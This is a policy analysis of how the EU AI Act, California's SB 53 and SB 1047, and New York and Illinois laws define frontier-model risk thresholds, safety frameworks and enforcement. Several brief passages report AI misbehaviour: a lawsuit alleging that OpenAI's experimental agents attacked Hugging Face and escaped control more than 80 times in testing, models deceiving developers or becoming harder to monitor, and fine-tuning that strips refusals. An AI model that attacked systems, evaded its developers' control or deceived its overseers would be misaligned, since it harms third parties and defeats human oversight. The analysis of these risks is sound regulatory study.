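The provider can try to rebut the presumption in its notification by showing that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this lets a provider dispute the risk but not the claim that its model matches the best ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows both arguments, which helps a company that used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model. The extra duties apply once the model passes the threshold, and a successful rebuttal lifts them only from the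 day the provider learns of the decision. If the rebuttal fails, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 operations if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, types of input and output (such as biological sequences), benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and numbers of users. The Commission presumes a high market impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

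A small model with unusual skill in biology could therefore qualify, as could a very popular model of middling ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines the popularity criterion. If the Commission designates a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

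The guidelines also say that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Fine-tuning that model with 1% of its original compute would take 3 × 10^23 operations, which is far below the threshold but can be enough to remove a model's refusals. Biden's order addressed this danger by covering models that someone could easily modify. The European system relies on the original provider, whose safeguards under the Code must withstand fine-tuning attacks.

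### When the frontier moves

Because the definition compares models with one another, a model's status can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of scientific ability, the best result at the time, and that a score of 60 is enough to coach a novice through a dangerous procedure. Two years later, the best models score 90. The older model can still coach the novice, but it no longer has high-impact capabilities because it does not match the most advanced models. A rival's new model that scores 60 would not have them either, although it could also coach the novice.

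There is a case for this result. If the older model is still on sale, an equally capable new model may add little risk, and the duties fall on the companies whose models might do something dangerous for the first time. The case is weaker if the older model has strong safeguards and the new one has none, because attackers could then get help from the new model that the older one refuses to give.

The definition of systemic risk has the same limitation, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A danger that every basic chatbot poses is arguably not a systemic risk in the legal sense, however serious it is.

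The compute presumption, by contrast, covers more models each year, including many well behind the leaders, because the threshold stays at 10^25 operations while companies buy more chips. But better algorithms also allow capable models to be trained with less compute than the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take only 5 × 10^24 in 2026, and the presumption would not apply to it. That may be correct under the relative definition, because the most advanced models would have improved by then, but it is the wrong result for anyone worried about what a novice can do with the model.

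The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how closely a model must match them. If only the best model counted, nearly all earlier models would drop out of the category whenever a better one was released, while counting the best fifty would include models that nobody considers frontier systems.

### The argument over 10^25

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement introduces *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. When the Code came out in July 2025, they warned that the compute threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models", and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving providers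 a fast way to contest the presumption, or basing thresholds on capability. They also suggested that the Commission could announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and one of the Code's chairs, also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism.

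The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law it adopts itself, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria ranked lower, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

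Critics are right that the 10^25 threshold no longer singles out frontier models, but a higher threshold would not necessarily be safer. A low threshold imposes paperwork on some companies whose models turn out to be ordinary, though they can argue for an exemption. If the threshold is high, the Commission must find the dangerous models below it and designate them one by one. Sparing local firms is a legitimate reason to raise the threshold, but it is not evidence about which models are dangerous.

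Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, which would bring the trigger closer to a capability threshold. Benchmarks cannot give the advance notice that a compute threshold does, but requiring notification at a low compute threshold, followed by a quick capability test, would keep the advantages of both.

The figure has so far stayed at 10^25. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the package postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Those rules cover particular uses of AI, not the most advanced models. The Commission's edition of the Act from 27 July 2026, which marks the Omnibus changes, shows none in Articles 51 and 52.

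### The risks on the Code's list

A provider of a model in the category must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Code offers one way to meet these duties, and a company that uses another must persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

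Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about. The Code's two examples are "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at stages from design to use of the weapons or materials.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
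- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The same two phrases, about barriers and impact, appear here too.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The Code's CBRN wording resembles that of Biden's order but covers more. The order's weapons example concerned "non-experts", whereas the Code's "malicious actors" can include a trained virologist or a state laboratory. The part about impact covers a model that helps a capable group make a worse weapon, even if the group could already make one. The Code also adds the release and distribution of a weapon to the list of stages. It joins the stages with "and", where the order had "or", but it tells signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose. A company would therefore have a poor argument if it claimed its model was harmless because it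 helped with only five of the six stages.

The Code's glossary does not define "significantly", which is as vague as "substantially" was in the order. The vagueness does less harm here because the phrase describes a subject that the provider must investigate, while tiers that the provider writes itself trigger the safeguards. A provider must assess CBRN risk even if it expects to find very little.

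Late in the process, the drafters changed how the Code treats other risks. Their third draft, from March 2025, had a compulsory list with the same four subjects and a separate list of risks that signatories could consider, including threats to fundamental rights. Civil society groups objected that this made considering those risks optional. The final text keeps the four subjects, but it also requires each signatory to compile a list of further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then identify which of them are systemic for its model. The examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. A company can still conclude that none of these further risks is systemic, but only after completing this process. Both versions require risk tiers for the four subjects.

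### Tiers that a company must write in advance

For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may also include estimates of risk or the model's tendencies. For other systemic risks, signatories can use a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit those risks. Existing company thresholds can serve as tiers, and OpenAI has written tiers to meet the Code.

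The Code's requirement that tiers be "measurable" should rule out the vaguest thresholds. For example, if a company has 200 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, "the model answers at least 70% correctly" is a measurable tier. "The model gives novices meaningful help" is measurable only if the company also describes how it would measure meaningful help. However, the Code does not define "measurable", and a company could argue that a vote by a panel of experts is a measurement.

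The company records its tiers in a safety framework and outlines the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts give the AI Office some warning and make it harder for a company to treat exceeding that tier as a surprise.

The deadlines matter because a company that already knows its model's test results could set its risk threshold just above them. A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Notification is due within two weeks of the company knowing that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the framework should be ready within about six weeks of that point. For a training run that lasts months, this would usually be before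 the main safety tests. The company can still update its framework afterwards, but it must log what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

### Safety margins and the decision to proceed

When the company compares its model with the tiers, the Code requires it to include a safety margin for error. The margin must cover abilities that may improve after the assessment, tests that failed to show everything the model can do, and safeguards that users may get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

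Suppose the tier starts at 70% on the laboratory questions and the model scores 64%. If testers with better prompts raised an earlier model's score by eight points, adding a margin of eight would put the new model at 72%, above the threshold. A margin of three would put it at 67%, below the threshold. The Code requires the company to justify its choice, so an arbitrary margin of three would be hard to defend if the company's own records showed a gain of eight. This requirement is weaker than a rule-out standard, since the company need not treat every doubtful result as having crossed the threshold.

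The risk from a model that reaches a tier may still be acceptable. The company must decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable with its safeguards in place, and may go ahead only if they all are. If any is unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the company must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and then assess the risk again.

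The company also estimates the probability and severity of harm, which it can express as a number, a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". The Code therefore allows, but doesn't require, the method that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend, which is to work back from a numerical limit on harm. The report on the model must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. That lets the AI Office see how much the company's conclusion depends on its safeguards.

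Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company may go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on the relevant tests and poses no materially different danger.

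This comparison could have led to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, because a company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The Code limits this problem by requiring that the reference model either went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code came out. A company therefore could not easily compare each new model with the one before it over a long series of small gains.

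### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The company sends the AI Office its report, including a detailed justification for accepting the risk, by the time the model goes on the market. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so the first official objection may come after the model is released.

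Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before release.

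The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The AI Office cannot use these powers to rewrite a tier directly. To challenge one, it would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, or that the model itself posed a risk serious enough to justify an order. The company could respond that it had followed every step in the Code. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. No court ruling or published standard yet sets how high an acceptable tier can be.

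On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received them, mainly companies that had not been in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

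*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions relate indirectly to the second layer, since a changed risk assessment could mean a changed tier or margin. None of these accounts describes the Commission rejecting a company's tier or its decision to accept a risk.

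### Whether self-chosen tiers restrain anyone

The case for the Code's approach is that a company commits itself before it knows how hard the commitment will be to keep. Once a model is ready and customers are waiting, its managers have a strong reason to decide that a worrying result is tolerable. With a risk tier already in writing, they must either add the safeguards they planned or change the document and explain why to an authority that can fine them. The company also knows its model better than any official does and can revise its tests faster than a legislature can revise a law.

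The objection is that each company chooses where to set its tiers. Suppose two companies have models that both score 55% on the laboratory questions. One has set its tier at 50% and must add safeguards, while the other has set it at 80% and can continue without adding them. Both companies defined measurable tiers in advance, including one they have not reached. The only provision that distinguishes them is the duty to justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and each company writes its own justification.

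In an open letter reported by Uuk, The Future Society, two other groups, and several researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would expose a company that misreported a score of 55%, but it would not help with the company that honestly reported 55% against a tier of 80%, because that dispute is about how much danger is acceptable.

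Setting tiers in advance therefore restricts a company's later changes more than its original choice. The Code does give the AI Office some basis for questioning the original choice, because it requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. The public gets at most a summary of each signatory's framework, but the AI Office receives the unredacted version, so it can see when one company's tier is far above those of its rivals and demand a reason. If all the companies set their tiers high, though, comparing them would not show this, and the office would need its own view of where the danger begins.

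Forming that view takes expert staff. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, but it had 36 when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

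## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois leave each company to write its own capability thresholds, as the EU does, but unlike the EU they specify how much harm the thresholds should guard against: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted its main definitions almost word for word, and California legislators are already trying to change some of those definitions.

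### "Catastrophic risk" in California's law

The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the act, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above one of the two figures. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

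- provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or acts with equally little supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Like Anthropic's federal draft, this is a risk threshold with a figure for severity but only adjectives for likelihood. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, even if nobody at the company did. "Material" rules out trivial risks, but the act gives no percentage. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a court could adapt that test. A one-in-four yearly chance that somebody will use the model to kill 1,000 people would surely be material and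 a one-in-a-billion chance would not, but the act gives little guidance on the probabilities in between. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the act does not require the risk to be "imminent", so a lasting rise in danger can count.

The act does not define "materially contribute" either. Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, jurors decide whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. A court might well read the act similarly.

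The choice of reading matters for a model that helps people who were already likely to succeed. Of two models compared earlier, one raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and the other raises it from 40% to 42%. Two of every three successful attackers using the first model would have failed without it, compared with only about one in 21 using the second. If contributing means making the difference between success and failure, the second model rarely contributes. If it means giving real help, the second model may contribute to all 42 successes in 100 attempts, including the 40 that would have happened anyway. Giving real help is closer to the ordinary meaning of "contribute", and on that reading a model could qualify even if it provided no uplift as the earlier sections measured it.

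"Expert-level assistance" also differs from uplift. It describes the quality of the help, whereas the test in President Biden's order was how far a model lowered the barrier for non-experts. The recipient could be a novice, a trained virologist or a state laboratory. The act does not specify which kind of expert the model must match. A model might diagnose a failed cell culture as well as a professor of virology but be no help with spreading a pathogen. The rest of the definition limits how much this matters, because expert help with one easy stage is unlikely to contribute materially to 50 casualties if the attacker still cannot manage the hard stages.

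The phrase "expert-level" may also exclude some dangerous help. A novice might benefit most from a patient, always-available tutor with the knowledge of a good undergraduate. If that help is not "expert-level", the weapons item does not apply, however many people die. A company could reply that making such a weapon always takes expert help at some point, which is plausible for many pathogens but less so for some simple chemical weapons.

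The cyber item has a larger gap because it covers only attacks that the model conducts without meaningful human supervision. It would not cover a $2 billion attack on a bank in which a criminal closely directed the model, even if he could not have written any of the code himself. The EU's Code, by contrast, covers models that lower the barriers for human attackers.

The words "single incident" prevent a company or a court from adding up small harms. If 20 people each used a model to poison five victims in unrelated attacks, 100 people would be hurt but no incident would pass the threshold. If a model stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 accounts, the $2 billion theft would look like a single incident if it took a weekend, but might not if it took a year. An earlier draft, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, referred to a "single incident,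 scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the year-long theft. That draft also required harm to more than 100 people, a number legislators halved when they narrowed what counts as one event.

### Information that is already public

Legislators added a late exclusion for risks from information that the public can already get, in a "substantially similar form", from some source that is not a foundation model. This is the closest thing in the act to a baseline. The exclusion plainly applies if a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook.

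It is harder to apply to a model that combines scattered facts. Suppose making a toxin requires 30 pieces of know-how, spread over a dozen scientific papers, two patents and a technician's blog. All 30 are public, but nobody has put them together, and two of the papers contradict each other on one step. The model collects the pieces, works out which paper is right, and writes a single procedure in plain English.

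The company could argue that each of the 30 facts is available elsewhere in nearly the same words, so the exclusion covers them all. The state could answer that the model's output was the complete procedure, which no public source contains in a "substantially similar form". The state has the better argument, because the words about form would add very little if only the individual facts mattered. The correct choice between the two papers is also information, and it may not appear in any of the sources.

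The answer could depend on what has already been published. If a public review article listed 28 of the 30 steps in order, the company could fairly call the model's version substantially similar, unless the two missing steps were the ones most novices fail at. The act does not specify whether to judge similarity by how much text the two versions share or by how useful the text is to an attacker.

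Personal coaching would usually fall outside the exclusion. If a user sends a photograph of a failed experiment and the model explains what went wrong, there is no public page about that photograph, although a general troubleshooting guide might come close. The exclusion also covers only information, so a company could not use it to excuse a model's actions, such as ordering materials or operating laboratory equipment.

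SB 1047, the California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, applied the exclusion to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". A dissertation held only in one Norwegian library would probably fail that test, but it may count as publicly accessible under SB 53. But SB 1047 did not mention the information's form, so a company could more easily have defended a procedure assembled from scattered facts.

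SB 53 is also stricter about which sources count. Under SB 1047, a company could have pointed to the output of an AI model too small for the bill to cover. SB 53 excludes every foundation model as a source, so a company cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This removes one cause of the "risk creep" described earlier, but maybe not entirely. People post chatbot answers on ordinary websites, and the act does not specify whether such a page is a source "other than a foundation model".

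### From compute to the company's own thresholds

A company takes on duties under SB 53 when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model poses a catastrophic risk. The law calls such a company a "frontier developer". The threshold is the same as in Biden's order and ten times the EU's. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".

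Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework", and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.

California requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature chose the harm, and each company works out which capabilities could lead to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's similar method uses explicit estimates of likelihood, which California does not require. One company could set its threshold at a particular score on a virology test, and another could set it at "meaningful help to a novice".

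Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require measurable tiers or a safety margin. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. An earlier version defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into "catastrophic risk" as they narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

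### What a developer can be penalised for

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
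- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The list does not include releasing a dangerous model. A company could set a very high threshold, test its model honestly, find that the model falls short of the threshold and release it. If an attacker then used the model to kill 60 people, the company would have broken none of these rules as long as it reported the incident within 15 days, although victims could still sue under other laws. A company that set a low threshold, found that its model had crossed it and skipped one of the safeguards it promised would owe a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

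This design gives companies a reason to promise little or to make vague promises. A company that materially changes its framework also has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could raise a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and justify the change afterwards. Publicity is the main check, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare the published frameworks.

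The maximum penalty for one violation is small for companies of this size. It is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it, one with revenue just over $500 million. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement without audits depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

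In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A threshold written into law in 2025 might well have been out of date within a year. This is a reasonable argument against fixing thresholds in a statute, but it does not justify exempting companies from making their own thresholds measurable.

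California's first big case over dangerous AI capabilities shows that SB 53 leaves much to older laws. In November 2026, the Attorney General sued OpenAI after the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. These allegations resemble two of the violations in SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The older laws were probably attractive partly because they let a court order a company to change what it does, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

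The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not necessarily have required the company to report these events. Under the act, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but only when the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so the state may not learn of near misses, which would be the most useful evidence of whether a company's thresholds are in the right place.

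### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047 would have made the definition of harm matter much more. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and from using such a model for most purposes other than training and testing it. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. Company A could have been liable for releasing its model even if it had fully followed its own policy.

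Critical harm included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", with no threshold for the number of casualties. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other grave harms of comparable severity were covered too. The cyberattack provision applied to a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack, so it could have covered a criminal who closely supervised the model, a case SB 53 misses, if the attack was on critical infrastructure.

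The earlier causal test was "caused or materially enabled". To enable something usually means to make it possible, which is more than contributing to it. If a model cut the time a group of chemists needed to make a weapon from a year to nine months, it contributed to the weapon, but a company could argue that it did not enable it. California thus replaced a strict duty with a light one and broadened the causal test. A broad definition makes some sense when the main consequence is that a company must write about the risk.

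SB 1047 also required each developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" would have had trouble meeting that standard. Of the SB 1047 provisions that legislators did not carry into SB 53, this one would have done the most to make capability thresholds precise.

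### New York and Illinois

New York began with a law closer to SB 1047. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The original text also used the term "critical harm", which *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused by or materially enabled by" a frontier model. The act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and had computing costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

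The original act had a further causal test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and calls this narrower than California's standard. If a model gives attackers a 26% chance of at least one success in a year, that risk is foreseeable and almost certainly material. But if "probable" means more likely than not, the harm is not a probable consequence of releasing the model for a year, though it might be over several years.

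When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced almost all of the text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a "frontier AI framework" replaced the "safety and security protocol", and "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions.

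The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still differs from California's law in a few ways. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" its thresholds, while California's law says "approaches". A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

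New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The office could specify how much detail a threshold needs, which would bring New York closer to the EU's requirement of measurable tiers. It would have a weaker legal basis for setting the thresholds itself, because the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

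Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. The law uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, and that the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

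| Law | Harm floor | Compute figure | Causal wording | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, $500 million | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | "caused or materially enabled" | Take reasonable care; do not release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26 | "materially contribute" | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days |
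| RAISE as signed (New York) | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | "caused by or materially enabled by" | Publish and maintain a safety protocol |
| RAISE as amended (New York) | As SB 53 | Over 10^26 | "materially contribute" | As SB 53, in more detail; report incidents in 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | Over 10^26 | "materially contribute" | As SB 53, plus a yearly audit; report incidents in 72 hours |

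Under the Illinois Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency requirements. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

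An auditor could therefore catch Company B, which skipped a safeguard. Company A would probably pass, since it did what its framework required and the audit covers compliance, not where the threshold should be. How much an audit can establish also depends on how the company wrote its threshold. An auditor can check a score of 70% on a named test, but if the threshold is "meaningful help", the auditor can check little more than whether the right people met and reached a decision.

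### Putting "trust but verify" into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as an answer to a dilemma, since legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that governments can check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

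The study identifies choices the state still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort the information it receives about incidents. Of these, the level of detail matters most for capability thresholds. If California accepts a framework that defines a threshold only as "meaningful help", other companies will have little reason to write anything more exact. The act could come to impose something like SB 1047's standard of objectivity, without being amended, if the Attorney General decides that such a framework is not a "compliant document". No court has decided whether the act's wording would support that reading.

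Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two recommendations concern verification, the weaker part of the law. The act gives state officials documents to read, but it doesn't give them the power to test models themselves or an auditor's report to compare with the company's account.

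### The argument over 10^26

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, criticizes the compute threshold. In its *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Maldonado writes that no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Biden's order introduced the figure. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Distillation also gives developers a way around the threshold.

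Maldonado proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still uses compute to define which models it covers.

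SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple, can be applied before training, and is tolerably easy for outsiders to verify, whereas a capability definition can't be applied before training. Since the compute threshold only determines who must write a framework, the company's own capability thresholds can still separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

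This reply answers the complaint about hundreds of models fairly well. The heaviest duties apply to companies, and only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. If 15 such companies produced all 200 models, they would need only 15 frameworks, but would still have to publish a report for each new model.

California's act does not deal with small dangerous models. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a second model with 2 × 10^25. The act counts the compute used to train and modify the second model, but does not mention the compute used to produce its training data, which the EU does count. The second model is therefore probably not a frontier model, and the company need not publish an assessment of it even if it gives the same help with a pathogen as the first. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but New York removed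 that provision when it adopted California's wording. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and might need another law. The yearly review will not necessarily lead to one, since it produces only recommendations and does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New triggers in AB 1 and SB 27

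Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would change these triggers. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure. The lower threshold would cover the distilled model in the example above, but not one trained with half as much compute.

AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. AB 1 would extend the definition to something an AI system does, which could go on for months inside a company before anybody was hurt.

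SB 27 adds a trigger based on research spending. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a "very large frontier developer" is one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including computing and staff pay, over the past 12 months. Such a company would face limits on how much of its compute it could devote to AI research, and would have to wait before using a new model for that research.

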